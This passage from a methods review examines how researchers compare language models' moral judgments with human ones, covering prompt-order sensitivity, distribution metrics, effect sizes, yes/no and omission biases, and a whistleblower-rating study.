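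Researchers summarise the choices with the average marginal component effect, which measures how much a feature changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. If people spare groups of humans 80 per cent of the time and groups of pets 20 per cent of the time, the effect of species is 0.6.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned the Moral Machine dilemmas into text and told models to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave valid answers about 95 per cent of the time, PaLM 2 almost 100 per cent and Llama 2 7B 80 per cent. Llama 2 13B almost never chose a case, so Takemoto left it out. The two GPT models had preferences closer to people's than PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B did.

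bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, used the same prompt for 52 models, including versions of GPT, o1, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They measured the straight-line distance between each model's nine effects and people's. A distance of 0.9 is what a model would get by missing every effect by 0.3. Newer versions were not consistently closer to people. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had a distance of 0.6, and the later GPT-4o had 0.9 to 1.0. For Google's 2B Gemma models, the distance rose from 1.1 to 1.2 and then 2.0 over successive versions.

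They also concluded that many models overemphasise certain principles. GPT-4's effect for species was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. But averaging over people who disagree pulls the human figure towards the middle, as it does with item means, so GPT-4 may be no more extreme than a typical person.

All these results depend on one way of asking the question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated Takemoto's test of Llama 2 7B and got nearly identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

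The reversal happened because the original scenarios were unbalanced. The first option spared the older group in 6,385 of 8,456 scenarios about age. A model that always picked the first option would therefore seem to favour the old by 51 percentage points, and one that always picked the second would seem to favour the young by the same amount. But with the original labels, Llama 2 chose the first option in only 53 per cent of its valid answers. If that share held for the age scenarios, the imbalance alone would create a preference of about 3 points. The imbalance therefore explains the reversal much better than it explains the original result.

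Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set and tried 16 versions of the prompt on open models. The table shows the percentage of valid choices that changed from the original version.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| "Case 2" listed before "Case 1" | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| The two scenarios swapped | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
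| Different separator between instructions and scenarios | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Instruction phrased as a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |

Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice in all 16 versions for 12.6 per cent of the scenarios, Llama 3 8B for 1.3 per cent and the two other models for almost none. This standard is demanding, because if each of the 15 changes had an independent 10 per cent chance of altering an answer, only 21 per cent of scenarios would keep the same answer throughout. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some choices would have changed without any edit. A new separator changed 11 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, and chance probably accounts for no more than that, so labels and order had a real effect.

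The larger models understood the task. When one option killed people and the other spared everyone, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99.7 per cent of the time with the original prompt. Oh and Demberg concluded that the large models fail at moral reasoning itself. A milder explanation is that many of the dilemmas are close calls for the model, so a small change to the prompt can change its answer. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in choosing to save more lives and to save humans over pets, which fits this explanation.

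Oh and Demberg expect people's values to be steadier than this, but they didn't test people on the 16 versions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order and wording shift human moral judgments too, and that nobody has settled whether the effects are larger in models than in people.

Later results suggest that models' answers have become more consistent but still vary with how a question is presented. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed 14.3 per cent of a model's verdicts on highly ambiguous scenarios, and 6.6 per cent after further training in moral argument. Although the training made the model less sensitive to order, it raised the share of answers that accepted the user's framing of a problem from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. None of these studies tested all 16 versions on a leading model from 2026.

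The usual remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and average the answers, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* did. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* used two orders, three phrasings and ten repeats, for 60 answers per scenario. Averaging cancels a preference for one position but can hide it. A model that always picks the first option will average 50 per cent, as if it had no preference between the answers. Researchers should therefore report both the average and how often the choice changes with the order.

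### Three questions that look alike

A researcher can ask a model for its own judgment, for the answer one person would give, or for the way a group of people would answer. Dillion and colleagues used all three in their 2026 study.

| What the prompt asks for | Instruction to the model | Claim the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | Rate this scenario | The model's values are acceptable |
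| One simulated person's answer | Answer as one randomly selected participant | The model can stand in for participants |
| A population's answers | Estimate how many participants would choose each rating | The model predicts average ratings |

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models separately what would be morally right, what people would do and what the model itself would decide when someone they know has done wrong, and the answers diverged. Answers to such different questions can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a model might rate an act −3 and correctly forecast that people will give it −1 on average.

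Studies that ask different questions should therefore not be pooled. Suppose people rate an act −1 on average. One study asks a model for its own judgment and gets −3, while another asks it to forecast people's average rating and gets −1.2. The errors are 2 and 0.2, and their average of 1.1 measures neither the model's judgment nor its skill at forecasting. If the first study used older models and the second newer ones, the effect of changing the question would look like an improvement in the models.

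### Comparing whole distributions

When people disagree, a model can match their average rating and still get the pattern of their answers wrong. Two measures show how far apart two distributions are. Let *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ be the shares of people and of model answers at rating *k*, and let *P*ₖ and *Q*ₖ be the shares at or below it. On a scale of whole numbers,

Total variation distance = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

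Earth mover's distance = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to move to make the distributions equal. Earth mover's distance is how far the answers would have to move, in scale points, averaged over all answers. Suppose half of the people rate an act −2 and half rate it +2, while the model always answers 0. Both means are 0, but every answer would have to move by two points, so the total variation is 1 and the earth mover's distance is 2. If the model split its answers evenly between −1 and +1, the total variation would still be 1, but the earth mover's distance would fall to 1.

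Dillion and colleagues used these measures to compare five ways of getting a distribution for each of their 144 moral scenarios:

- **Repeated sampling** used 500 ratings from the model.
- **Proportions** asked what share of people would choose each rating.
- **Mean and standard deviation** asked for both figures and built a bell curve from them, cut off at the ends of the scale.
- **Expanded summary** also asked about the shape of the curve, including whether it had two peaks.
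- **Hybrid** averaged the stated proportions with the bell curve.

In each cell below, total variation comes first and earth mover's distance second. Lower is better.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65, 1.43 | 0.61, 1.18 | 0.54, 1.10 | 0.63, 1.16 |
| Proportions | 0.47, 1.61 | 0.38, 1.13 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.55, 1.92 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.32, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.79 | 0.30, 0.65 | 0.37, 1.02 |
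| Expanded summary | 0.46, 0.82 | 0.46, 1.00 | 0.40, 0.74 | 0.43, 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.35, 1.03 | 0.31, 0.81 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.39, 1.15 |

For GPT-5, proportions and the hybrid tied for best. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the mean and standard deviation worked best. For GPT-4o-mini, the hybrid had the lowest total variation, but the mean and standard deviation had a slightly lower earth mover's distance. For Qwen-3-32B, the mean and standard deviation had the lowest total variation, and the expanded summary had the lowest earth mover's distance.

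However, stated proportions were less accurate than repeated sampling for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen-3-32B, as measured by earth mover's distance. On the scenarios that worked with every method, only the expanded summary beat repeated sampling for Qwen-3-32B on that measure. GPT-5's best result still put more than a quarter of the answers in the wrong place. Sampling noise explains some of this error, because with about 90 raters per scenario, even a perfect forecast of the population would have a total variation of roughly 0.1.

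A bell curve fits well when most people's ratings cluster around one value, but not when the public is evenly divided. In the example with ratings of −2 and +2, even if a model correctly stated a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the resulting curve would peak at 0, where nobody answered, and its total variation distance from the actual ratings would be about 0.75.

The comparison on moral scenarios also changes the question along with the method. Repeated sampling asked for the model's own rating, while the other prompts asked about human participants, so the comparison is not a fair test of how well repeated sampling forecasts people's answers. The survey of family and gender roles is a better test because its repeated prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly selected participant. Repeated sampling still did worst. For GPT-4.1 and the pooled answers from all 32 countries,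 its total variation was 0.52, against 0.13 for proportions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.55 and 0.24.

Persona prompts came between the two at 0.37. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer as each of 500 real respondents per country. The model's average answer was 2.64, compared with 2.86 for the respondents. The prompt told the model to infer conservatively where information was missing, which may have made its answers more alike. Personas added useful variation, but asking directly about the population worked better and needed far fewer model calls.

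Models' stated confidence did not reliably identify their bad ratings. GPT-5's confidence had a correlation of −.02 with the size of its error on average moral judgments, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when it was further off. GPT-5's confidence was more informative about its estimated proportions, where higher confidence went with a smaller total variation (r = −.39).

### Yes-or-no verdicts on real dilemmas

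*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares the distributions of human and model verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset has 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma. Ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families judged each dilemma as many times as people had. There were only two possible answers, so total variation is the gap between the shares of human and model verdicts that the behaviour was acceptable.

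The average gap was 25 percentage points for the best single models (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 28 for Claude models. Pooling answers from all the models reduced it to 22. Giving the models an age and gender did no better than asking the GPT models directly. A yes-or-no format is also a problem because some models lean towards "no" whatever the question.

The gap between the GPT models and people grew to about 34 points on dilemmas that divided people almost evenly. Some of this growth is arithmetic, because a model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap of 5 points when 95 per cent of people agree and 45 points when 55 per cent do. The GPT models' gap on the most divisive dilemmas was somewhat smaller than such a model's would be, but they were still far more one-sided than people.

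Russo and colleagues then told the models which values to weigh, drawing them at random according to how often people mention them when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 dilemmas they had not used to build the list of values. This is good evidence that varied instructions can produce more varied verdicts. But the reported gap of 5 points on the most divisive dilemmas looks too small, because with 32 model answers, even a model with exactly the right probability would miss an even split by about 7 points on average.

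People and models also read different texts. The human verdicts came from commenters who read the original posts, chose which ones to answer and could see other people's comments. The models read versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to remove signs of the forum. Russo and colleagues checked that readers of both versions understood the main facts in the same way, but this doesn't show that they would reach the same verdict. Russo and colleagues could test that by asking a new group of people to judge a sample of the rewritten dilemmas, one verdict each, without seeing any comments.

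## Comparing experimental effects instead of ratings

Some differences in how people and models answer shift all of a model's ratings by about the same amount. For example, a model might tend to give high numbers whatever the question, or apply a wrongness scale more strictly than people do. Researchers can often remove such a shift by comparing effects. They take two versions of a scenario that differ in one feature, measure how much people's average rating changes between them, and check whether the model's rating changes as much. Many published experiments already include two such versions to test the feature's effect.

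### What cancels and what remains

Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be people's average ratings without and with the feature, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the model's. If the model's ratings follow people's along a straight line, m = a + bh, then

m₁ − m₀ = (a + bh₁) − (a + bh₀) = b(h₁ − h₀)

Subtracting one condition's rating from the other's cancels the constant offset *a* but not the stretch *b*. Suppose people rate a lie −1 if it protects a friend and −2 if it protects the liar. A model that rates everything one point lower gives −2 and −3, so its effect is −1, the same as people's. A model that multiplies people's ratings by 1.5 gives −1.5 and −3, so its effect is −1.5, and selfishness appears to affect its ratings 50 per cent more than people's. In measurement invariance terms, the offset is a difference in intercepts and the stretch is a difference in loadings.

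Dividing one effect by another also removes the stretch. If telling the lie to a parent lowers people's ratings by 0.5 points, selfishness has twice that effect. The stretched model's effects are −1.5 for selfishness and −0.75 for lying to a parent, so the ratio is still 2. This works only if the effect in the denominator is clearly different from zero.

A researcher may want to know about the offset itself. Comparing effects cannot show whether a model is too strict, because a model that rates every act two points too harshly still shows the same differences between conditions as people do. The method is suited to testing whether a model judges by the same considerations as people.

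Accurate ratings don't guarantee accurate effects. If the model's errors in the two conditions are *e*₀ and *e*₁, its error on the effect is *e*₁ − *e*₀. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model that is 20 points too high in both conditions gets the effect right, while a model that is 4 points too low in one and 4 points too high in the other is off by 8 points.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how closely accuracy on individual answers is related to accuracy on treatment effects. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries read one of 11 climate messages or none. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answered as each participant, and two regression formulas fitted to human data served as a benchmark. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, almost as accurate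 as the formulas' predictions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the formulas. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on effects was only .10.

The mismatch also affected the choice of prompt. Li and Ji chose prompts using answers from people who had read no message, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Showing the models answers from similar respondents matched individual answers best for all three models, but it increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that asked the models to reason from a theory of values and norms reduced that error in eight of the nine.

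Part of the weak correlation is probably unavoidable. Most of a 25-point error on one person's answer comes from quirks that nobody could predict, and these average out when researchers calculate an effect. The correlation might be stronger for item means. Predictions of effects need to be tested separately, but the weak correlation doesn't show that models can't make them at all. Wu and Dreher cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models forecast average effects across many experiments.

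### Standardised effects

Many papers report an effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. Suppose a feature moves both people's and a model's average rating by 0.5 points. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, *d* is 0.33. If repeated runs of the model have a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* is 5. The model looks 15 times as sensitive to the feature, although both averages moved by the same amount.

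Converting *d* to a correlation doesn't help. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Fisher's z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

People's *r* is then .16 and the model's .93, and their values of Fisher's *z* are 0.17 and 1.65.

Sampling settings can therefore create a large effect. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports running 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, on GPT-4o and on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. At low temperatures, the answers hardly varied and the effect sizes were too large. Fewer answers were usable at high temperatures. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) had already found an extreme lack of variation in text-davinci-003. They could not analyse six of their 14 studies because different runs gave nearly identical answers. Three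 of the other eight replicated.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind, testing GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 on 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models replicated 73 to 81 per cent of main effects, which are the effects of single features, and 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Rates were lower for studies about race, gender and ethics.

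The gap between main effects and interactions may come partly from the human data. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single difference with the same number of people in each group. Published interactions may therefore include more flukes than published main effects do, and no model should reproduce those.

Fisher's *z* was two to three times as large in the models as in the human studies. For small effects, *z* is about half of *d*, so a model would produce this result if its answers shifted exactly as much as people's but varied only a half to a third as much. Abdurahman and colleagues had found standard deviations 7 to 11 times smaller in GPT-3.5. Low variation could therefore explain all of the inflation, so the ratio of *z* values can't show whether the models' ratings moved too far.

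Low variation in the models' answers also makes trivial shifts statistically significant. Where the original studies found no effect, the models produced a significant one 68 to 83 per cent of the time. Cui and colleagues note that this could reflect cleaner data, but it makes significance alone nearly useless for predicting whether people would show an effect. The direction of the effect adds some information. If the models' spurious effects are equally likely to go either way, about 38 per cent of the original null findings would produce a significant result in the direction a researcher had predicted, about half the rate for genuine findings. A significant result in the predicted direction might therefore help a psychologist decide which of ten experiments to run first, but it's weak evidence that any one effect exists.

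A newer model did much better in one experiment. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. Some of them also saw an AI-generated credibility label. GPT-5.2, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B answered in the role of those participants.

| | Variance explained by the label (partial η²) | Rating gap between headlines from one's own side and the other side |
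|---|---|---|
| People | .003 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 | about 0 |

The middle column is a standardised measure, so Llama's very large figure may partly reflect how little its ratings varied for other reasons. The right-hand column avoids this problem because it is in scale points. GPT-5.2 was close to people on both measures, and its shifts correlated with people's at .86 across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label.

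Researchers should report effects in scale points. If they need a standardised figure to compare several studies, they can divide both effects by the human standard deviation. In the example above, people and the model would then both have an effect of 0.33.

### Which features change a model's verdict

Effects can also show what a model's judgments depend on. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It uses stories from 24 cognitive science papers, 144 about whether someone caused an outcome and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible. Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each story. In one story, a computer crashes if two people use it at once, and Jane logs on in the morning although company policy reserves mornings for Lauren. 92 per cent of people said Jane caused the crash.

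Two experts marked which features each story contained. Features of the causal stories included whether an event was abnormal and whether someone broke a rule. Features of the moral stories included whether the harm was avoidable, whether it was a means or a side effect, and whether the act required personal force. Nie and colleagues then calculated a weight for each feature using the average marginal component effect, which was also used in the Moral Machine. Here, that effect is the change in the share of people's "yes" answers, or in a model's probability of "yes", when the feature is present.

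Overall agreement was higher for newer models. Nie and colleagues sorted answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" (between 40 and 60 per cent "yes"). On the moral stories, the model's category matched people's in 27 per cent of cases for GPT-3 curie, 32 per cent for text-davinci-002 and 42 per cent for GPT-4, but only 20 per cent for text-davinci-003. Even GPT-4 scored below the 47 per cent that a rater would have got by always answering "ambiguous", since people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 was better at telling the clear cases apart. In pairs of one act that people permitted and one that they rejected, it assigned the permitted act a higher probability of "yes" about 74 per cent of the time.

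A model could agree with people more often without weighing the factors in a story more like they did. On the causal stories, text-davinci-003 matched people more often than text-davinci-002 did (41 against 38 per cent). But people tend to blame whoever broke a rule, and text-davinci-002 leaned the same way, while text-davinci-003 picked out whoever did something statistically unusual. On the moral stories, people were more permissive when an act also saved the person doing it, whereas text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more permissive when it saved only others. People also generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this difference.

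These weights are less reliable than the effects in an ordinary experiment, because the stories with a feature also differ from the stories without it in other ways. Randomly assigning features would fix this, but the stories came from papers with different aims. There are also only 62 stories. If the share of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of 0.25 across stories and half of them have a given feature, the 95 per cent interval for that feature's weight is about ±0.12. All the models are now old, so the method matters more than the weights.

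### Inaction and the word "no"

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and for a preference for answering "no". Neither effect should depend on a dilemma's content.

In the first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the conflicts between self-interest and the common good, the models seemed more altruistic than people.

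404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option in about half of the dilemmas, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant changing nothing. With equal numbers of each kind of dilemma, the models would average about 75 per cent and people about 50. The whole difference comes from dilemmas in which helping took no action, but a researcher who compared only the averages would mistake it for greater generosity in the models.

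To separate the preference for "no" from the preference for inaction, researchers have to ask each question both ways round. In an example from 404 Media, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" pose the same choice, but "no" means staying in reply to one and leaving in reply to the other. Let *p*₊ be the share of answers in favour of helping when "yes" means helping, and *p*₋ the share when "no" means helping. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, combines them as

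Stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

Response bias = p₊ − p₋

If a model answers "yes" 20 per cent of the time when asked about leaving and "no" 70 per cent of the time when asked about staying, its stance is −0.1, slightly against helping, and its response bias is −0.5. A study would report that the model rarely helps if it asked only about leaving, and that it usually helps if it asked only about staying.

Cheung and colleagues repeated their test with reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, then with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. The models showed both biases each time. On the Reddit conflicts, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. In a preprint, Cheung and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o was an exception in the second study, so the strength of the bias may depend on the dilemmas.

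Their fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, but the version without that training and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, did not. Training for chat therefore seems to have introduced the biases in Llama, though a result from one model family doesn't establish that the same is true of the others.

Huang tested newer models and found that a "no" bias can have several causes. In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes", its position and the act of affirming something usually go together. Huang separated them using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million calls to ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3 Flash. Half the questions printed "yes" first and half printed "no" first, which gave one response bias for each order. Half the sum of the two biases is the effect of the word, and half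 their difference is the effect of its position.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the bias was −0.91 with "yes" printed first, where −1 would mean that the model always answered "no". The words themselves accounted for −0.70 of this and their order for −0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08, but it strongly preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42) when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order. In a yes-or-no question, a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes" would cancel out.

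Every configuration that Huang tested had at least one bias of this kind. An experiment can therefore produce a false effect if changing the scenario also changes what "yes" means or which option comes first. One example is the Moral Machine preferences that reversed when Oh and Demberg changed the labels. Letting a model answer in its own words avoids the problem. Huang had models from two families classify such answers, and the classifications agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both had scored. Huang didn't run the same test on people, so the experiment can't show how much of each bias people share with the models.

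### The motives of a whistleblower

Wu and Dreher's study, which used ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, shows how much a comparison can depend on the choice of effect. People used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate the motives and character of Dr Bauer, a physician who either reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or keeps silent about it.

The first human sample had 125 people, recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, who read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. The second had 742 people from an online panel, who read that they had heard about the fraud some time after it happened. Each model answered 200 times per condition for each sample, as Germans of varying age, gender and student status.

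The table shows how far the average rating moved from silence to any kind of disclosure in the version that the 125 people read.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
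| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

Disclosure raised both people's and every model's ratings of Dr Bauer's character. A constant offset or a stretched scale can't explain the mismatch in the wish to help, because if people's effect is zero, multiplying it by any number still gives zero. The 95 per cent interval for people ran from −0.50 to 0.48, so the difference between people and Llama (+0.65) is less certain than the differences between people and the other models. But the larger sample supports the finding. Weighting its condition means by group size gives a change of −0.08 for people, against +1.5 to +3.4 for the models.

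Averaging the three kinds of disclosure hides important differences. The next table compares each kind with silence separately, using the same 125 people.

| | Wish to help, hospital | Wish to help, regulator | Wish to help, newspaper | Hostility, newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.14 | +0.29 | −0.44 | +1.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.76 | +1.77 | +1.69 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +2.66 | +2.52 | +0.15 |
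| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.12 | +2.19 | +2.16 | +1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.50 | +1.19 | −0.73 | +1.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.58 | +3.58 | +3.41 | −0.17 |

People's average of −0.01 combines two small rises with a fall. Going to a newspaper made Dr Bauer seem more hostile and, if anything, less helpful. Llama, the smallest model, reproduced both changes, and Gemini reproduced most of the rise in hostility. The other three models rated going to a newspaper almost the same as reporting to the hospital. But Llama rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08), while people's ratings rose from 2.70 to 3.38.

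The size of an effect also depends on how far the starting rating is from the top of the scale. DeepSeek rated the silent Dr Bauer's sense of duty at 3.98, so disclosure could add at most 2.02 points. It added 1.74, or 86 per cent of the possible increase. People's ratings started at 2.37 and rose by 70 per cent of the possible increase. DeepSeek's effect is therefore smaller in points but larger as a share of the available range. Depending on the model, 45 to 71 per cent of answers gave all three duty items the maximum rating. All of Gemini's answers about reports to the hospital or regulator did so.

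This ceiling also makes a difference between the human samples harder to interpret. The larger sample rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower (95 per cent interval 0.13 to 0.55), while the models' ratings changed by no more than 0.07 points between the two versions. An equivalence test with a limit of 0.20 points found no meaningful change in any of the models. But the ratings can't show a small drop if a model would still answer 6 after a slightly less favourable description.

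The cause of the difference between the two human samples' ratings is also unknown. The samples read different versions, but they also came from different places, and their average ages were 34 and 49. Students made up 30 per cent of one and 6 per cent of the other. Wu and Dreher therefore don't claim that hearing about the fraud second-hand lowered the ratings. To test that, a researcher would have to randomly assign members of a single group to the two versions.

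People who saw Dr Bauer as hostile gave lower character ratings, and this link was significantly weaker in every model except Gemini. The ceiling may have contributed to this too, because ratings that hardly vary can't be strongly related to anything. Wu and Dreher didn't preregister their analyses and used only one story.

### Noise and inflation in the human effects

An effect is harder to measure than a rating because it contains the noise of two averages. With 25 raters per version and a standard deviation of 1.8, the 95 per cent interval grows from ±0.71 points for one item mean to ±1.00 for the difference between two, which is too wide to detect most of the effects in this section. Narrowing it to ±0.25 takes about 400 people per version. Asking the same people to rate both versions requires fewer participants. If their two ratings correlate at .6, the interval for 25 people shrinks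 to ±0.63. But participants who see both versions may notice what changed and guess the purpose of the study.

Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a noisy study reaches significance mostly when chance exaggerates the effect. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a large attempt to repeat positive findings. The replication rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of success, with a median of 49 per cent. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications.

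A model that reproduced those original effects exactly would therefore overestimate the typical effect by a factor of about 2.5. If the effects in the 156 experiments are inflated to the same degree, the models' standardised effects were five to eight times too large, rather than two to three times. Where a large replication exists, its estimate is a better baseline than the original paper's.

A model may also have seen famous effects described in its training data, which is a problem even when the scenario is new. Many effects are easy to guess without that exposure. For example, it takes little knowledge of people to predict that they will think better of a doctor who reports fraud. The rating of Dr Bauer's wish to help is a better test because common sense suggests that it should rise too, but it didn't rise among the people in the study.
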